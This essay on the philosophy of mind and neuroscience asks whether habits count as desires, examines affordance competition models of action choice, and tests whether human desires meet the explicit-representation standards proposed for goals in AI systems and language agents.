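Another reply is that the driver lets herself steer by habit because the usual route is usually fine, and she would intervene if the result mattered. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) offers some support. It reviews experiments in which a cue associated with a reward makes people more inclined to perform the action that earns it. This tendency survived weak devaluation of the reward, such as letting people eat their fill, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted it. Similarly, the man in the cinema might eat stale popcorn but not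 mouldy popcorn.

The driver who knows about the blocked road is the obvious counterexample, since the result does matter to her. A model by Zhang and colleagues shows how she could fail to intervene in time. Each response gains support until one reaches a threshold. Habit determines how much support a response starts with, and current goals determine how fast it gains more. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the threshold is 10. The old route starts at 8 and gains 1 at each step, while the new route starts at 0 and gains 3. The old route reaches 10 after two steps and the new one would need four, so she takes the old route although her goals favour the new one by three to one. If the habit were weaker and the old route started at 5, it would need five steps, so the new route would reach the threshold first and she would go the right way.

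On this model, nearly every act depends on both habit and desire, and there may be no clear answer as to which of them produced it. The model also avoids a problem that Eder and Dignath raise for the idea of a supervisor that monitors habits and steps in when necessary. On that idea, something would have to decide when the supervisor steps in.

A person's readiness to stop a habit when it causes trouble doesn't show that she wants to do it. Someone who taps her foot, for example, would stop if it annoyed her neighbour. If she keeps tapping, she has no objection to it, but she may not want to tap.

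The remaining argument for counting habits as desires is that a desire is only a disposition to act, which a habit plainly is. But the preferred version of this account covers only actions that people believe will get them what they want, and the driver turns while believing that the road leads nowhere. So the account that seems most favourable to habits excludes the clearest of them. It easily covers the man who has come to love his evening walk, because if it rained he would walk on a treadmill or at least go out later.

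A desire probably causes most habits, and sustains many of them in the loose sense that the person would object to them if they stopped being useful. But a habit in the learning theorists' sense does not itself count as a desire on most philosophical accounts. Schroeder's reward theory could go either way. It identifies desires with connections that drive reward learning, and a value-free habit comes from a different learning signal, though dopamine carries that signal too.

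### How much of a day the argument covers

This would matter a great deal if most behaviour were habitual in that sense. Nebe and colleagues cite research suggesting that a large part of everyday behaviour is habitual, but the estimate depends on the definition. According to Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, health psychologists classify a behaviour as habitual when people report doing it automatically. But an automatic behaviour can still stop as soon as its outcome becomes worthless.

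Long training has mostly failed to make volunteers keep responding for an outcome after it has been devalued, and even the action slips that researchers can produce may not be habits. In *Action Slips*, Wood and Mitchell taught students to move a joystick one way when the screen was green and the other way when it was blue, with each movement earning points towards a different snack. In the test, a picture showed which snack was available, and the screen colour served only as a signal to respond. Students made more errors when the colour had been paired with the wrong movement in training. But those with 24 training trials slipped about as much as those with 240, which is surprising if slips come from a link that practice strengthens.

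In another experiment, Wood and Mitchell showed both snacks with a cross through the worthless one, and the slips were no longer statistically significant. They treat this as evidence of goal-directed behaviour, but the data were only about twice as likely if the colour had no effect as if it had one. They also excluded anyone who scored below 80% in the test, which may have removed some people with the strongest habits as well as those who had misunderstood.

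None of this shows that habits are rare outside the laboratory, where people repeat the same acts for years. Slips reveal a habit only when it conflicts with what the person wants, and most routines involve no such conflict. If the woman at her desk wants coffee at ten every day and goes down for it, her behaviour fits a desire and a habit equally well. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to tell her one morning that the café has only decaf and see whether she still gets up.

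## Affordance competition and choice without a central decider

In the model of the driver who takes the blocked road, two responses gain support until one reaches a threshold, and no other part of her brain chooses between them. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek thinks many choices work like this. He calls his version the affordance competition hypothesis in *Cortical mechanisms of action selection* (Cisek, 2007). Affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, are the actions the present situation makes possible. Cisek proposes that the brain prepares several of them at once, and that they compete in the circuits that control movement.

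The hypothesis challenges the serial picture in which the brain perceives a situation, decides what to do, and then plans the movement. Psychologists developed that picture in the mid-20th century to explain abilities such as playing chess, where a person thinks for a long time before moving. Cisek and Kalaska (2010), in *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices*, accept that answering a friend's e-mail probably works roughly this way. But a mouse running from a cat can't stop to decide. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier (2014), in *On the challenges and mechanisms of embodied decisions*, describe a mouse running towards an obstacle. From a distance it can run straight ahead without choosing which side to pass on, but as it gets close it has to commit to the left or right while still running. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier argue that brains evolved mainly for choices like this,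 and so can prepare, evaluate and carry out actions at the same time.

### How the competition works

Cells in the parietal and premotor cortex each fire most for movements in one direction. If there is a cup on the woman's left and another on her right, two groups of cells become active, one for each possible reach, and each group inhibits the other. Input from other regions strengthens one group relative to the other. The prefrontal cortex (PFC) supplies rules, the basal ganglia supply predictions of reward, and the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) supplies the values of the options. When one group is active enough to suppress the other, she makes the corresponding reach.

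A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a small bias can settle the matter. Let L and R be the activity of the two groups, and I_L and I_R their inputs. At each step,

L ← L + I_L − 0.5R
R ← R + I_R − 0.5L

If both inputs are 5 and both groups start at 10, nothing changes, and the two reaches stay equally prepared. Now suppose the left cup contains coffee, which she wants, and this adds 1 to I_L.

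| Step | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 21.4 | 0.6 |

If the threshold for moving is 20, she reaches left after six steps. A bias of 2 would cut that to four. The bias is small compared with the inputs, but the groups inhibit each other, which magnifies any difference between them.

In the brain, this competition would take place in many connected areas at once, and different biases could enter in different places. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier suggest that the choice depends on which areas first commit strongly enough to pull the others into a "distributed consensus". They also suggest that the cortex determines where to reach, while the basal ganglia help determine whether to reach at all. This would explain why switching off the main output of the basal ganglia makes movements less vigorous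 without impairing the choice between them.

### Evidence for several plans at once

In 2005 Cisek and Kalaska showed monkeys two spots in opposite directions, either of which could become the target of a reach. After a delay, a nonspatial cue told the monkey which spot was correct. *Should I stay or should I go?* describes how cells in the dorsal premotor cortex signalled both reaches during the delay. After the cue, activity for the correct reach grew stronger and activity for the other was suppressed. If the brain worked serially, choosing a target before planning the reach, the monkeys should have had no plan until the cue appeared, or one plan based on a guess.

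Payoffs affect the same cells. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier describe an experiment in which the border of each target indicated a small, medium or large reward. When two targets were on the screen, a cell that preferred one of them fired faster if that target's reward was larger and more slowly if the other's was. When there was only one target, the reward made no difference. A rule that divides each value by the total behaves in this way:

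activity = m × V₁/(V₁ + V₂)

where m is the cell's maximum rate, V₁ is the value of its preferred target and V₂ is the value of the other. If the three rewards are worth 1, 2 and 3, the cell's activity for a medium reward is 0.67m against a small one, 0.5m against another medium one and 0.4m against a large one. With no second target, V₂ is zero and the activity is m whatever the reward. The simplified competition above doesn't reproduce this, because nothing in it limits the activity for a lone target.

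The value of the other target mattered much more when the targets were 120 or 180 degrees apart than when they were 60 degrees apart. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier regard this as critical. Competition between reaches should depend on the angle, because a monkey can blend two similar reaches but not two opposite ones. A comparison of values alone should not, because three drops of juice are better than two by the same amount wherever the targets are. This is good evidence that reach plans interact. However, another region could have compared the values first and sent the result to the premotor cortex, where the angle had its effect.

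Results from a task with changing evidence make a simple handover from decision to movement less likely. Fifteen tokens jumped one at a time, every 200 milliseconds, into one of two targets, and monkeys had to guess which target would end up with more. They could answer at any time, and answering early saved time. Activity in the premotor and primary motor cortex rose and fell with the probability that each target would win, well before the monkeys committed to a choice. About 280 milliseconds before they moved, premotor activity for the chosen target reached about the same level on every kind of trial, consistent with a threshold. The longer the monkeys waited, the less evidence they needed. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier attribute this to a growing urgency signal, which lets a smaller difference between the options trigger a choice.

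In people, researchers can measure how ready a movement is by sending a magnetic pulse into the motor cortex and recording the resulting muscle twitch. Klein-Flügge and Bestmann (2012) asked volunteers to choose between two rewards, which differed in size and probability, by pressing with the left or right hand. In other trials, they told volunteers which hand to use. *Action Selection and Motor Decision Making* reports that twitches in the right hand began to differ between right-hand and left-hand presses 510 milliseconds before the movement when people chose, but 330 milliseconds before it when they followed instructions. While people were choosing, the excitability of the motor pathway also tracked the values of the options. This fits the affordance competition hypothesis, but doesn't show that the motor cortex contributes to the choice.

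The fastest choices seem the least likely to involve deliberation. In an experiment by Nashed and colleagues, people moved a hand between two obstacles while a force sometimes pushed the arm sideways. After a medium push, the arm sometimes returned to its path and sometimes went around an obstacle to a different target. Muscle activity in the two cases already differed 45 to 75 milliseconds after the push, which Cisek and Pastor-Bernier consider too soon for any brain region involved in deliberation to have changed the choice. But the volunteers knew beforehand that any target would do, so the quick response could have carried out an earlier decision to accept whichever was easiest.

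### Counter-evidence from single trials

Most of these recordings come from one or a few cells at a time, averaged over many trials. Averaging can falsely suggest that a monkey plans two reaches at once. Suppose that cells preferring the right fire 20 spikes per second when the monkey plans to reach right and 4 when it plans to reach left, and that cells preferring the left do the opposite. If the monkey plans only a right reach on half of the trials and only a left reach on the rest, both groups average 12 spikes per second, as they would if it had two half-strength plans on every trial.

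Cisek and Kalaska had a test to rule out that the monkey planned only one reach at a time, but it assumed that the monkey guessed left and right equally often. Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, simulated a monkey that plans one reach at a time but nearly always starts with the same one. The test wrongly indicated two simultaneous plans. A cell tuned to the favoured target fires early in the trial even if the cue later points the other way, so its activity can look like a second plan.

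Dekleva and colleagues then recorded at least 108 neurons at once in each session as two monkeys waited to learn which of two opposite targets was correct. At each moment they compared the pattern of activity with the patterns for single reaches. They also simulated two kinds of double plan, which produced patterns close to those for both single reaches. An index of closeness to both exceeded a set threshold in 84% of the simulated double plans for one monkey and 87% for the other, but in only 6% and 3% of the real patterns. When they analysed the same recordings by the older method of averaging, the results seemed to show two plans.

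The monkeys' first plans strongly influenced their choices. On trials without a cue, the early plan usually predicted the reach. On trials with a cue, the monkeys chose the wrong target 16% and 27% of the time, and over 90% of these errors matched the first plan. Sometimes a monkey adopted the correct plan after the cue and then went back to its original one. This is also hard to reconcile with the serial picture, because a central decider that had taken in the cue should not have returned to the wrong plan.

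Despite this result, the premotor cortex may be able to hold more than one plan at a time. Dekleva and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easy and required no memorization, so the monkeys may have used a simpler strategy than animals in earlier studies. Extensive training might also lead to two simultaneous plans, but then holding both might not be a normal part of choosing. If the monkeys in the earlier experiments also planned one reach at a time, the competition might consist of plans that replace one another, or it might occur elsewhere. Motor circuits could still help to make the choice, but some of the best evidence that they prepare the options in parallel would be gone.

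### Reaching between two targets

Behaviour seems to avoid the problem of averaging, because each reach has its own path. Flanagan Lab's *Decision-making in action* describes experiments in which people see two possible targets and must start moving before learning which is correct. They initially aim between the two, then correct their path. If the brain has prepared both reaches, the movement could be the average of two plans.

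However, aiming between the targets is also a sensible single plan. Suppose the targets are 30 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead and equally likely. Someone who aims straight ahead always has to turn 30 degrees, while someone who aims at one target turns either 0 or 60 degrees. Both turn 30 degrees on average, but if the effort of turning grows with the square of the angle, the average effort is 30² = 900 for the middle path and (0² + 60²)/2 = 1,800 for the direct one. A person with only one plan would then do better to take the middle path.

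Cisek and Pastor-Bernier note that when people have to choose quickly, they often aim between targets that are close together but pick one at random when the targets are far apart. The competition model predicts this because similar reaches involve overlapping groups of cells and opposite reaches don't. But people might also do this strategically, since a middle path gets harder to correct as the targets move apart. A better test would make the middle path a bad choice even for close targets, for instance by allowing too little time to correct it. People who still aimed in the middle would probably be averaging two plans, while people who switched to one target would be acting strategically.

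Other behavioural evidence is also ambiguous. *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* reports that people started moving later and found it easier to stop when they had to choose between two targets than when they had only one. It attributes both effects to competition that weakens each plan, but a person with a single plan that she isn't sure about might also start later and stop more easily.

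### Signals of choice across the brain

If many brain areas jointly determine a choice, signals of that choice should be widespread. The brain-wide recordings from mice fit this prediction because signals about the coming wheel turn extended even to midbrain and hindbrain regions, where activity built up after the striped patch appeared. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier cite earlier recordings in which activity in many cortical areas came to reflect the same choice about 150 milliseconds into a simple decision.

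A choice made in one place and then broadcast would also soon be visible everywhere. A mouse about to turn a wheel also changes its posture, and many areas may be responding to the change in posture. Cisek and Kalaska included the lateral intraparietal area among the circuits that appear to make decisions about eye movements. When Katz and colleagues silenced it, the monkeys' judgements hardly changed, though other tissue may have compensated. To show that a choice is distributed, an experimenter would have to disturb several areas separately, early enough to change the choice and not just the movement.

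### James's case against decisions as causes

Tom James, a psychologist at Indiana University, goes further than Cisek and denies that decisions cause actions at all. His paper *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (2025), which appeared in a journal in 2026, attacks four assumptions: that the brain works in separate stages, that each stage causes the next, that the person controls the process at will, and that the process uses inner representations. The central argument is short:

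1. Only physical things can cause physical things.
2. Actions are physical, but decisions are mental and not physical.
3. So decisions do not cause actions.

According to James, neural activity causes both the action and the experience of deciding, and neither causes the other. He compares a decision to an object's centre of gravity. Moving part of the object changes its centre of gravity, but nobody can move the part by changing the centre of gravity. When someone treads on something sharp, he thinks nerve activity causes both the scream and the pain, and the pain doesn't cause the scream.

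In *We do not have a decider in our brain*, from Indiana University, James argues that describing people as making decisions is helpful, but that the brain needs no decision-making process to produce behaviour that fits the description. His model is a robot with a few simple modules for sensing and moving, which follows walls as if it had a strategy, though nobody built one into it. He also objects that a central controller would be like a person inside the head, who would need another person inside their own head, and so on without end.

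Most people who think that everything is physical would reject James's second premise. On their view, a decision is a physical process in the brain described in psychological terms, so it can cause an action as any other neural process can. James says that a university can't call the police to a protest, since only its president can. But if "the university called the police" just means that the president called them on its behalf, the statement is true and describes a real cause. The reasoning that excludes decisions would also exclude desires, so the woman would never go downstairs because she wants a coffee. James needs more than an analogy to support a premise with that consequence.

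The robot shows that behaviour can look strategic without a strategy, just as the special heater showed that a room can stay near 20 degrees without a stored number. It doesn't show that people are built like the robot. One could compare the two by making wall-following harmful and seeing whether the robot stopped, as experimenters devalue a food and see whether rats stop working for it. Many animals do stop, without learning by trial and error that the action has become pointless.

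The regress is only a problem if the controller is as clever as the whole person, and a threshold or a circuit that compares two numbers is not. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* suggests that similar, fairly ordinary selection mechanisms serve many situations, and reports that magnetic stimulation of prefrontal areas changes which actions people select. James's target may also be rather dated. *How action selection can be embodied* says that very few scientists would now explicitly endorse the strict sequence of perceiving, deciding and acting, but also considers it highly unlikely that decisions are merely links between sensing and moving.

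James's alternative may reintroduce goals. He holds that actions seem goal-directed because feedback loops keep adjusting what the animal senses until it matches internal set points. A thermostat's set point is clearly an explicit representation. If an animal's set points are like that, it has at least some explicit goals, but if they are like the balance point of the special heater, it may have none.

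### Where the biases come from

The affordance competition hypothesis still needs desires, since something has to favour one action over another. In the example of the two cups, the woman's desire for coffee would be whatever adds 1 to the input for the left reach. Patients with frontal damage may show what happens without such input. Cisek and Kalaska note that these patients often can't suppress actions towards distracting objects even while planning to do something else, much like the man who combs his hair with his doctor's comb.

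The premotor cells do not themselves represent how desirable an option is. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier say that they only reflect a competition biased by desirability. Under the rule for their activity, value cannot be read from a cell's firing rate, because a cell might fire at half its maximum rate whether the two rewards on offer are small or large. However, Cisek and Pastor-Bernier think that values in the OFC, which do not depend on the alternatives, would be useful for biasing the competition. To that extent, the hypothesis still uses a value code but gives it a different role.

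They add that the brain doesn't strictly need a common scale of value, because the biases can combine in the competition itself. Suppose that thirst adds 2 to the left reach, and a rule that guests take their drinks first subtracts 3. The result is −1, so she leaves the cup alone, although no cell holds the total value of taking it. But the strengths of the connections still determine how much thirst counts against good manners. They work like an implicit exchange rate, just as the fuse wire's melting point is an implicit limit.

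Some biases may reflect how good a food was to an animal when it was hungry, rather than what the food is worth now. In nature, animals usually meet foods one at a time, and a small fruit found in the dry season is more rewarding than a large one found in a time of plenty. Alex Kacelnik and colleagues have shown that animals that learn about foods this way sometimes choose the smaller reward when they meet both together.

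Whether any of this counts as representation depends on what the word means. In an e-mail posted on the forum thread *Affordance Competition Hypothesis*, Cisek remarks that if correlation is enough, a heartbeat represents running speed. The five conditions require more than correlation, and a bias could meet several of them if it followed the coffee rather than the movement. If somebody swaps the cups, the extra input has to shift from the left reach to the right one, which can happen reliably only if something tracks which cup holds the coffee and links that cup to the woman's desire for coffee. Looking at the cup might provide that link, because Cisek and Pastor-Bernier suggest that an animal can direct its gaze to an object and then grasp whatever it is looking at.

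The premotor cortex seems to depend on information of this kind from elsewhere. In *Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity*, Wang, Montanède and colleagues (2019) trained monkeys to judge which of two colours was more common in a checkerboard and then reach to a target of that colour. When the checkerboard came first, the monkeys could judge the colour but did not yet know where to reach, and very few premotor cells reflected the colour. Decision-related activity appeared only once the monkeys had also seen the targets, so some other part of the brain must have held the judgement in the meantime.

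### Choosing a career

Cisek and Pastor-Bernier limit their claim to choices between concrete actions. They say nobody would suggest that a banker decides between two investments through a competition between signing one dotted line and signing another. James likewise excludes tasks that require long reasoning. Both accounts, as they stand, therefore leave out many of the desires that matter most to people, such as the wish to live by the sea.

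Cisek and Pastor-Bernier hope to extend their account of affordance competition to opportunities that a person learns about, such as making a rival back off by showing her teeth, or saving money to buy a house later. They suggest that the brain treats these opportunities as higher-level affordances, which also compete under the influence of biases. They think the expansion of the frontal lobes in primates may have extended the older mechanism in this way.

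The extension loses much of what made the hypothesis testable. The angle between two reaches can be measured and predicts how strongly they inhibit each other, but there is no such angle between careers in nursing and law. A woman choosing between them also has nothing in front of her that specifies the options, as the cups specify two reaches. She has to think of the options, imagine what each would be like years from now, and keep the question open for months, including while she sleeps. If the options are imagined outcomes and the biases are estimates of how much she would like them, the extended account comes close to the theory that people compare values.

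Some people probably do enter a career such as nursing without choosing it in one go, as a defender of affordance competition could argue. They fill in a form, attend an interview and accept a place, each time choosing between actions available at the time. But filling in the form, attending the interview and moving to another city have no movement in common, and the alternatives differ each time. If someone would also look for another college after the first rejected her, something must keep favouring whatever leads to nursing. Such a lasting bias would have to depend on the outcome, and it would function as a goal.

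## Whether human desires meet the standard set for machines

Someone who keeps looking for a way into nursing after one college rejects her has something in her brain that works as a goal. Several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed conditions a machine must meet to have a goal or a desire. If people don't meet those conditions, either the conditions are wrong or people have fewer goals and desires than they think.

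### What writers require of a machine

Evan Hubinger and colleagues set one of the strictest conditions in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They distinguish the purpose engineers train a system for from a goal the system itself pursues. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Hubinger later told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that this definition was very mechanistic. He also mentioned another approach, Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

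A system can have an explicit objective without doing any search. *Selection vs Control* gives the example of a guided missile, which may track its target in a simple model of its surroundings but calculate its course from a formula. It would then have no goal in the 2019 sense, and neither would the digital thermostat. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) does not require search. It defines a desire as any inner representation of a situation that the system is to bring about, or any ranking of such situations, and concludes there are good reasons to credit many AI systems with desires. Taken alone, though, this definition also fits the number in the thermostat's register.

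In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) require both inner representations and stable dispositions to act. They consider large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word and then trained further as assistants. They take five conditions on representation from different philosophical theories. Inner states must carry information, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models meet all five.

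Their main example is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without ever seeing a board or the rules. Researchers could tell from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that changing the activity for one square also changed the network's next move to suit the altered board. Nobody has managed this kind of experiment with a goal in a monkey's prefrontal cortex. But the Othello experiment concerns the network's representation of the board, and there is no evidence that the network plans ahead to win.

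Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on dispositions inconclusive, because a slight change of wording can make a language model behave very differently. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own desires, or that one stable desire, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behaviour.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) are more confident about language agents, programs that combine a language model with written files of memories, plans and goals. One such agent lived in a simulated town, and its description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agent has a desire for the party under dispositional and interpretationist theories. They argue that it also has one under Fodor's theory,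 because a sentence about the party has content and helps to cause the agent's behaviour. They make exceptions for theories that require pleasure and theories that define desire by the details of human psychology.

Butlin denies that hunger is a desire and thinks a desire requires more than a represented goal. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argues that programs are agents if they learn by reinforcement, because such learning is sensitive to how useful an output is as a means to something else. According to Millière and Buckner, his more recent work sets a higher bar for desire, requiring that a system use its goals in practical reasoning and have learned a coherent, integrated set of them. Most agents built on language models do not meet this standard because their designers specify their goals.

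Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness is an objective property that can be measured. An observer who watches a mouse run towards cheese can't tell whether it wants that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Looking inside a system may not help, because different systems can realize the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its connection strengths. The classifier did no better than chance.

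That result shows that a single readout may not work for many different networks. But the five conditions require a constant code only within one system, and nobody expects the same neurons to stand for coffee in two people. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite El-Gaby and colleagues' mice as animals that reach goals without representing them. The cells that tracked progress towards any goal did not represent the particular goal, but other cells in the same mice predicted which locations the mice would visit.

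### The parity argument

An online post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, turned the 2019 definition against its own standard example. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that another optimizer has produced, and human beings, as products of evolution, are supposed to be the prototype. The post replies that people clearly don't fit the definition, because "Most optimization we do is implicit". Applied to desires in general, the argument is:

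1. A system has a desire only if it explicitly represents what it wants.
2. Many human desires involve no explicit representation of what the person wants.
3. People really have those desires.
4. So a system can have a desire without explicitly representing what it wants.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Few writers hold the first premise in this general form. Fodor required explicit representation only for desires that are currently causing something, and Hubinger and colleagues were defining optimizers, not desires. But the premise still matters in practice, because an engineer who finds no explicit goal inside a machine may conclude that the machine isn't trying to get anything.

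To test the second premise, the table scores five kinds of wanting on the five conditions. "Disputed" covers both conflicting results and missing experiments.

| | Carries information | Simple readout | System uses it | Constant code | Separate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economic choice** (value signals in the OFC) | Met | Met | Disputed | Unmet | Disputed |
| **A maintained goal** (activity in the PFC) | Met | Met | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
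| **Hunger** (AgRP neurons) | Met | Met | Met | Unmet | Met |
| **A habit** (whatever triggers the response) | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
| **A fast reach** (premotor activity) | Met | Disputed | Disputed | Unmet | Unmet |

For economic choice, it doesn't matter whether cells in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) signal value or only preference, because either would indicate how much the monkey wants the juice. Researchers disagree about whether the brain uses this signal to choose, because applying electrical current to the OFC shifted monkeys' choices, but silencing the region left rats' familiar choices intact. The code isn't constant, because the cells rescale their responses when the range of offers changes.

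The maintained goal does not fail any condition outright, but the evidence is limited. Experimenters have decoded destinations from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys but not of rats. In one region the same readout worked throughout a trial, while in other recordings the code seemed to change partway through. Nobody has altered a goal signal to see whether the animal goes to a different destination.

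Of the human desires, hunger comes closest to meeting the standard. Stimulating the AgRP neurons with light makes a well-fed mouse eat. Hunger falls short only because these neurons go quiet when a hungry mouse finds food, even though the mouse still wants to eat. But philosophers disagree about whether hunger is a desire, and a thermostat meets the standard better than hunger does.

A habit fails the standard by definition, because whatever triggers a rat's habitual press stays the same when the rat stops wanting pellets. The trigger therefore carries no information about the rat's current desire for pellets that could be read out, used or changed. If the brain also stores a value for the movement of pressing, that value might come closer to the standard, but it would not represent a desire for pellets.

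During a reach, premotor activity varies with the relative reward even when the movement is the same. An experimenter could read from it which of two cups a person wants more, but not how much she wants either. Researchers still dispute whether these cells help make the choice or only prepare the movement. The same cells represent coffee or tea depending on where the cups are, so extra activity in the cells for leftward reaches would favour whichever drink is on the left.

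The written goal of the agent in the simulated town meets the standard for explicit representation better than any of these human and animal cases. The sentence about the party describes the agent's goal and means the same thing every day, and the program feeds it into each day's plan. Anyone can edit it without changing the other goals in the file. Its weak point is the readout, because a language model has to do a lot of computing to use a sentence. A strict requirement of explicit representation may therefore exclude people more readily than it excludes some machines.

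The table doesn't prove the second premise. Each row describes one kind of neural activity, mostly in monkeys or rodents, whereas the premise is that nothing in a person's brain would qualify. Experimenters haven't looked nearly widely enough to establish that. Evidence that motivation is spread out doesn't prove it either. O'Reilly (2020), in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, describes goals as distributed over outcomes that matter to the body or the emotions, plans for action, and overall usefulness, with separate circuits through the frontal lobe for each. Each of those circuits could still contain an explicit code.

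The second and third premises are also in tension. Explicit representation is most clearly absent in habits, but habits are also where it is most doubtful that the person wants the outcome. When the desire is beyond doubt, as when a thirsty monkey chooses juice, at least part of the representation seems to be present. To refute the first premise, a critic needs a case where the desire is clearly present and the representation is clearly absent.

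Standing desires may provide a counterexample to the first premise. While Romeo sleeps, he still wants Juliet to fare well, though perhaps no activity in his brain stands for her welfare. But if his brain stores the desire in a form he can recall as soon as he wakes, the desire may be explicit, like a number in an idle computer register. A better case, adapted from Rajcic and Søgaard, is a client whose therapist tells her that she is really searching for recognition. She may have wanted it for years without any one state that stands for recognition, only a set of reactions to praise, neglect and rivals. Interpretationists would accept this as a desire, and Fodor could call it derivative. If the interpretationists are right, the first premise is false, but Fodor's narrower claim about desires that are now causing action could still be true.

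### Four ways to respond

The simplest response is to drop the requirement and attribute desires on the basis of behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that under purely dispositional and interpretationist theories, many simple programs would have desires, as would language agents. To exclude thermostats, Dennett attributes desires to a system only when doing so explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact.

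Behaviour can be hard to interpret even in a simple setting. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move square by square through a grid towards a goal square. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door to unlock. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. The moves alone don't show whether the agent wanted the key, wrongly assumed that it needed it, or was simply drawn to it, much as Lhermitte's patient was drawn to the comb on the doctor's desk.

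Another response is to weaken the requirement, so that a distributed code is enough if the rest of the system can read and use it. In the discussion of *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, one commenter similarly drops the requirement that machines optimize but still talks about goals. Economic choice, maintained goals and hunger could then all qualify, but habits would not. Economic choice and maintained goals would still need better evidence that the brain uses the signals.

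Researchers can still test a machine against the weaker requirement. Arghal and colleagues used classifiers to read the agent's internal activity and recovered a rough map that included the agent's position and the goal square. They needed a nonlinear readout, so the agent fails the usual linear test, but Pohl and colleagues would not count that against it. A bigger problem is that the agent could see the whole grid, so the map shows that it had registered where the goal square was, but not that it wanted to get there.

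Anyone who relaxes the conditions for people has to relax them for machines too. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that a belief in a language model must be readable by the same method across different subjects. In one test, classifiers that had learned to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. This failure resembles the lack of constancy in the OFC, which defenders excuse because the rest of the circuit seems to compensate, but it differs in kind. When OFC cells rescale, a larger reward still produces a larger response, so the signal still represents value. The classifiers had apparently learned to detect something other than truth.

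A third response keeps the requirement and denies that habits are desires. Chris Heathwood draws a similar line between being genuinely attracted to something and merely being disposed to get it, though his reason is that satisfying a compulsion doesn't seem to make a person's life go better. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent is genuinely attracted to an action only when it chooses the action by reasoning from its basic goals. They think this would exclude rote habit and drug addiction.

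Setting habits aside works for the driver who turns towards the blocked road, but less well for the smoker who searches the house at midnight and then drives to a petrol station. She reasons effectively from her goal, so excluding her requires the further claim that the drug has hijacked the normal process. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* finds that existing accounts of genuine desire match people's intuitions poorly and proposes two others. On both, any machine that can have desires can have genuine ones. Setting habits aside also doesn't deal with standing desires, or with the client who wants recognition.

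The remaining response is to accept that folk psychology is partly false. On this view, people are mistaken when they say that the driver turned left because she wanted to get to work. A limited mistake like this is easy to accept, and the slips people make under time pressure support it. Ramsey and colleagues considered the much more sweeping possibility that beliefs and desires don't exist. That is harder to believe of a woman who goes to another café when the first is closed, since her wish for coffee predicts what she will do in places she has never been. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a milder possibility for language models, that there is no definite fact about whether existing concepts of the mind apply to them and that philosophers should design better concepts. The same could be true of people if "desire" covers both the pull of a cue and the considered worth of an outcome.

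The weaker requirement fits the evidence best for desires that are currently motivating someone, and it goes well with the view that habits are not desires for their outcomes. It is much less plausible for standing desires, which may be only dispositions.

### What a machine might still lack

Even if the parity argument succeeds, it removes only one reason for denying that machines have desires. It gives no reason to think they have any, since a stone has no explicit representations either. People may have desires because of something else that machines lack.

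Bodily need is an obvious candidate for what separates human desires from those of machines. Salt depletion changed what was worth having for the rats, though nobody had given them a new goal. A language agent's file can contain the sentence "You are hungry", but nothing happens to the program if it never eats. This difference may not be permanent, because a robot that had to find its own electricity would have something like a need. And some human desires, such as the wish to live by the sea, do not serve the body.

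*Desire homuncularism* develops a suggestion from Dennett's late work that a mind which really cares about anything has parts that care in simpler ways. It compares a company with a volunteer club. The company keeps pursuing profit when it replaces an employee, but the club's aims shift when members come and go, because those aims consist of what the members want. Success at the company's single aim is also easier to fake, since someone can alter a spreadsheet, whereas faking the club's success means deceiving every member. On this view, the Go program AlphaGo doesn't care about winning, and language models may have rich models of the world but very thin goals.

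The distributed control found in animals fits this picture to some extent, because thirst, habit and the value of an outcome can each push behaviour in a different direction. But no experiment shows that a circuit cares about anything, and a thirst-sensing cell may be no more than a switch. The comparison also may not separate brains from neural networks. A network's aims can shift when someone changes its connections, so it might count as a club too, unless each part must actively maintain itself, as living cells do. *Desire homuncularism* sets roughly that condition, but in functional terms, so a machine could in principle meet it. It also leaves open whether clubs and nations would then have moral status.

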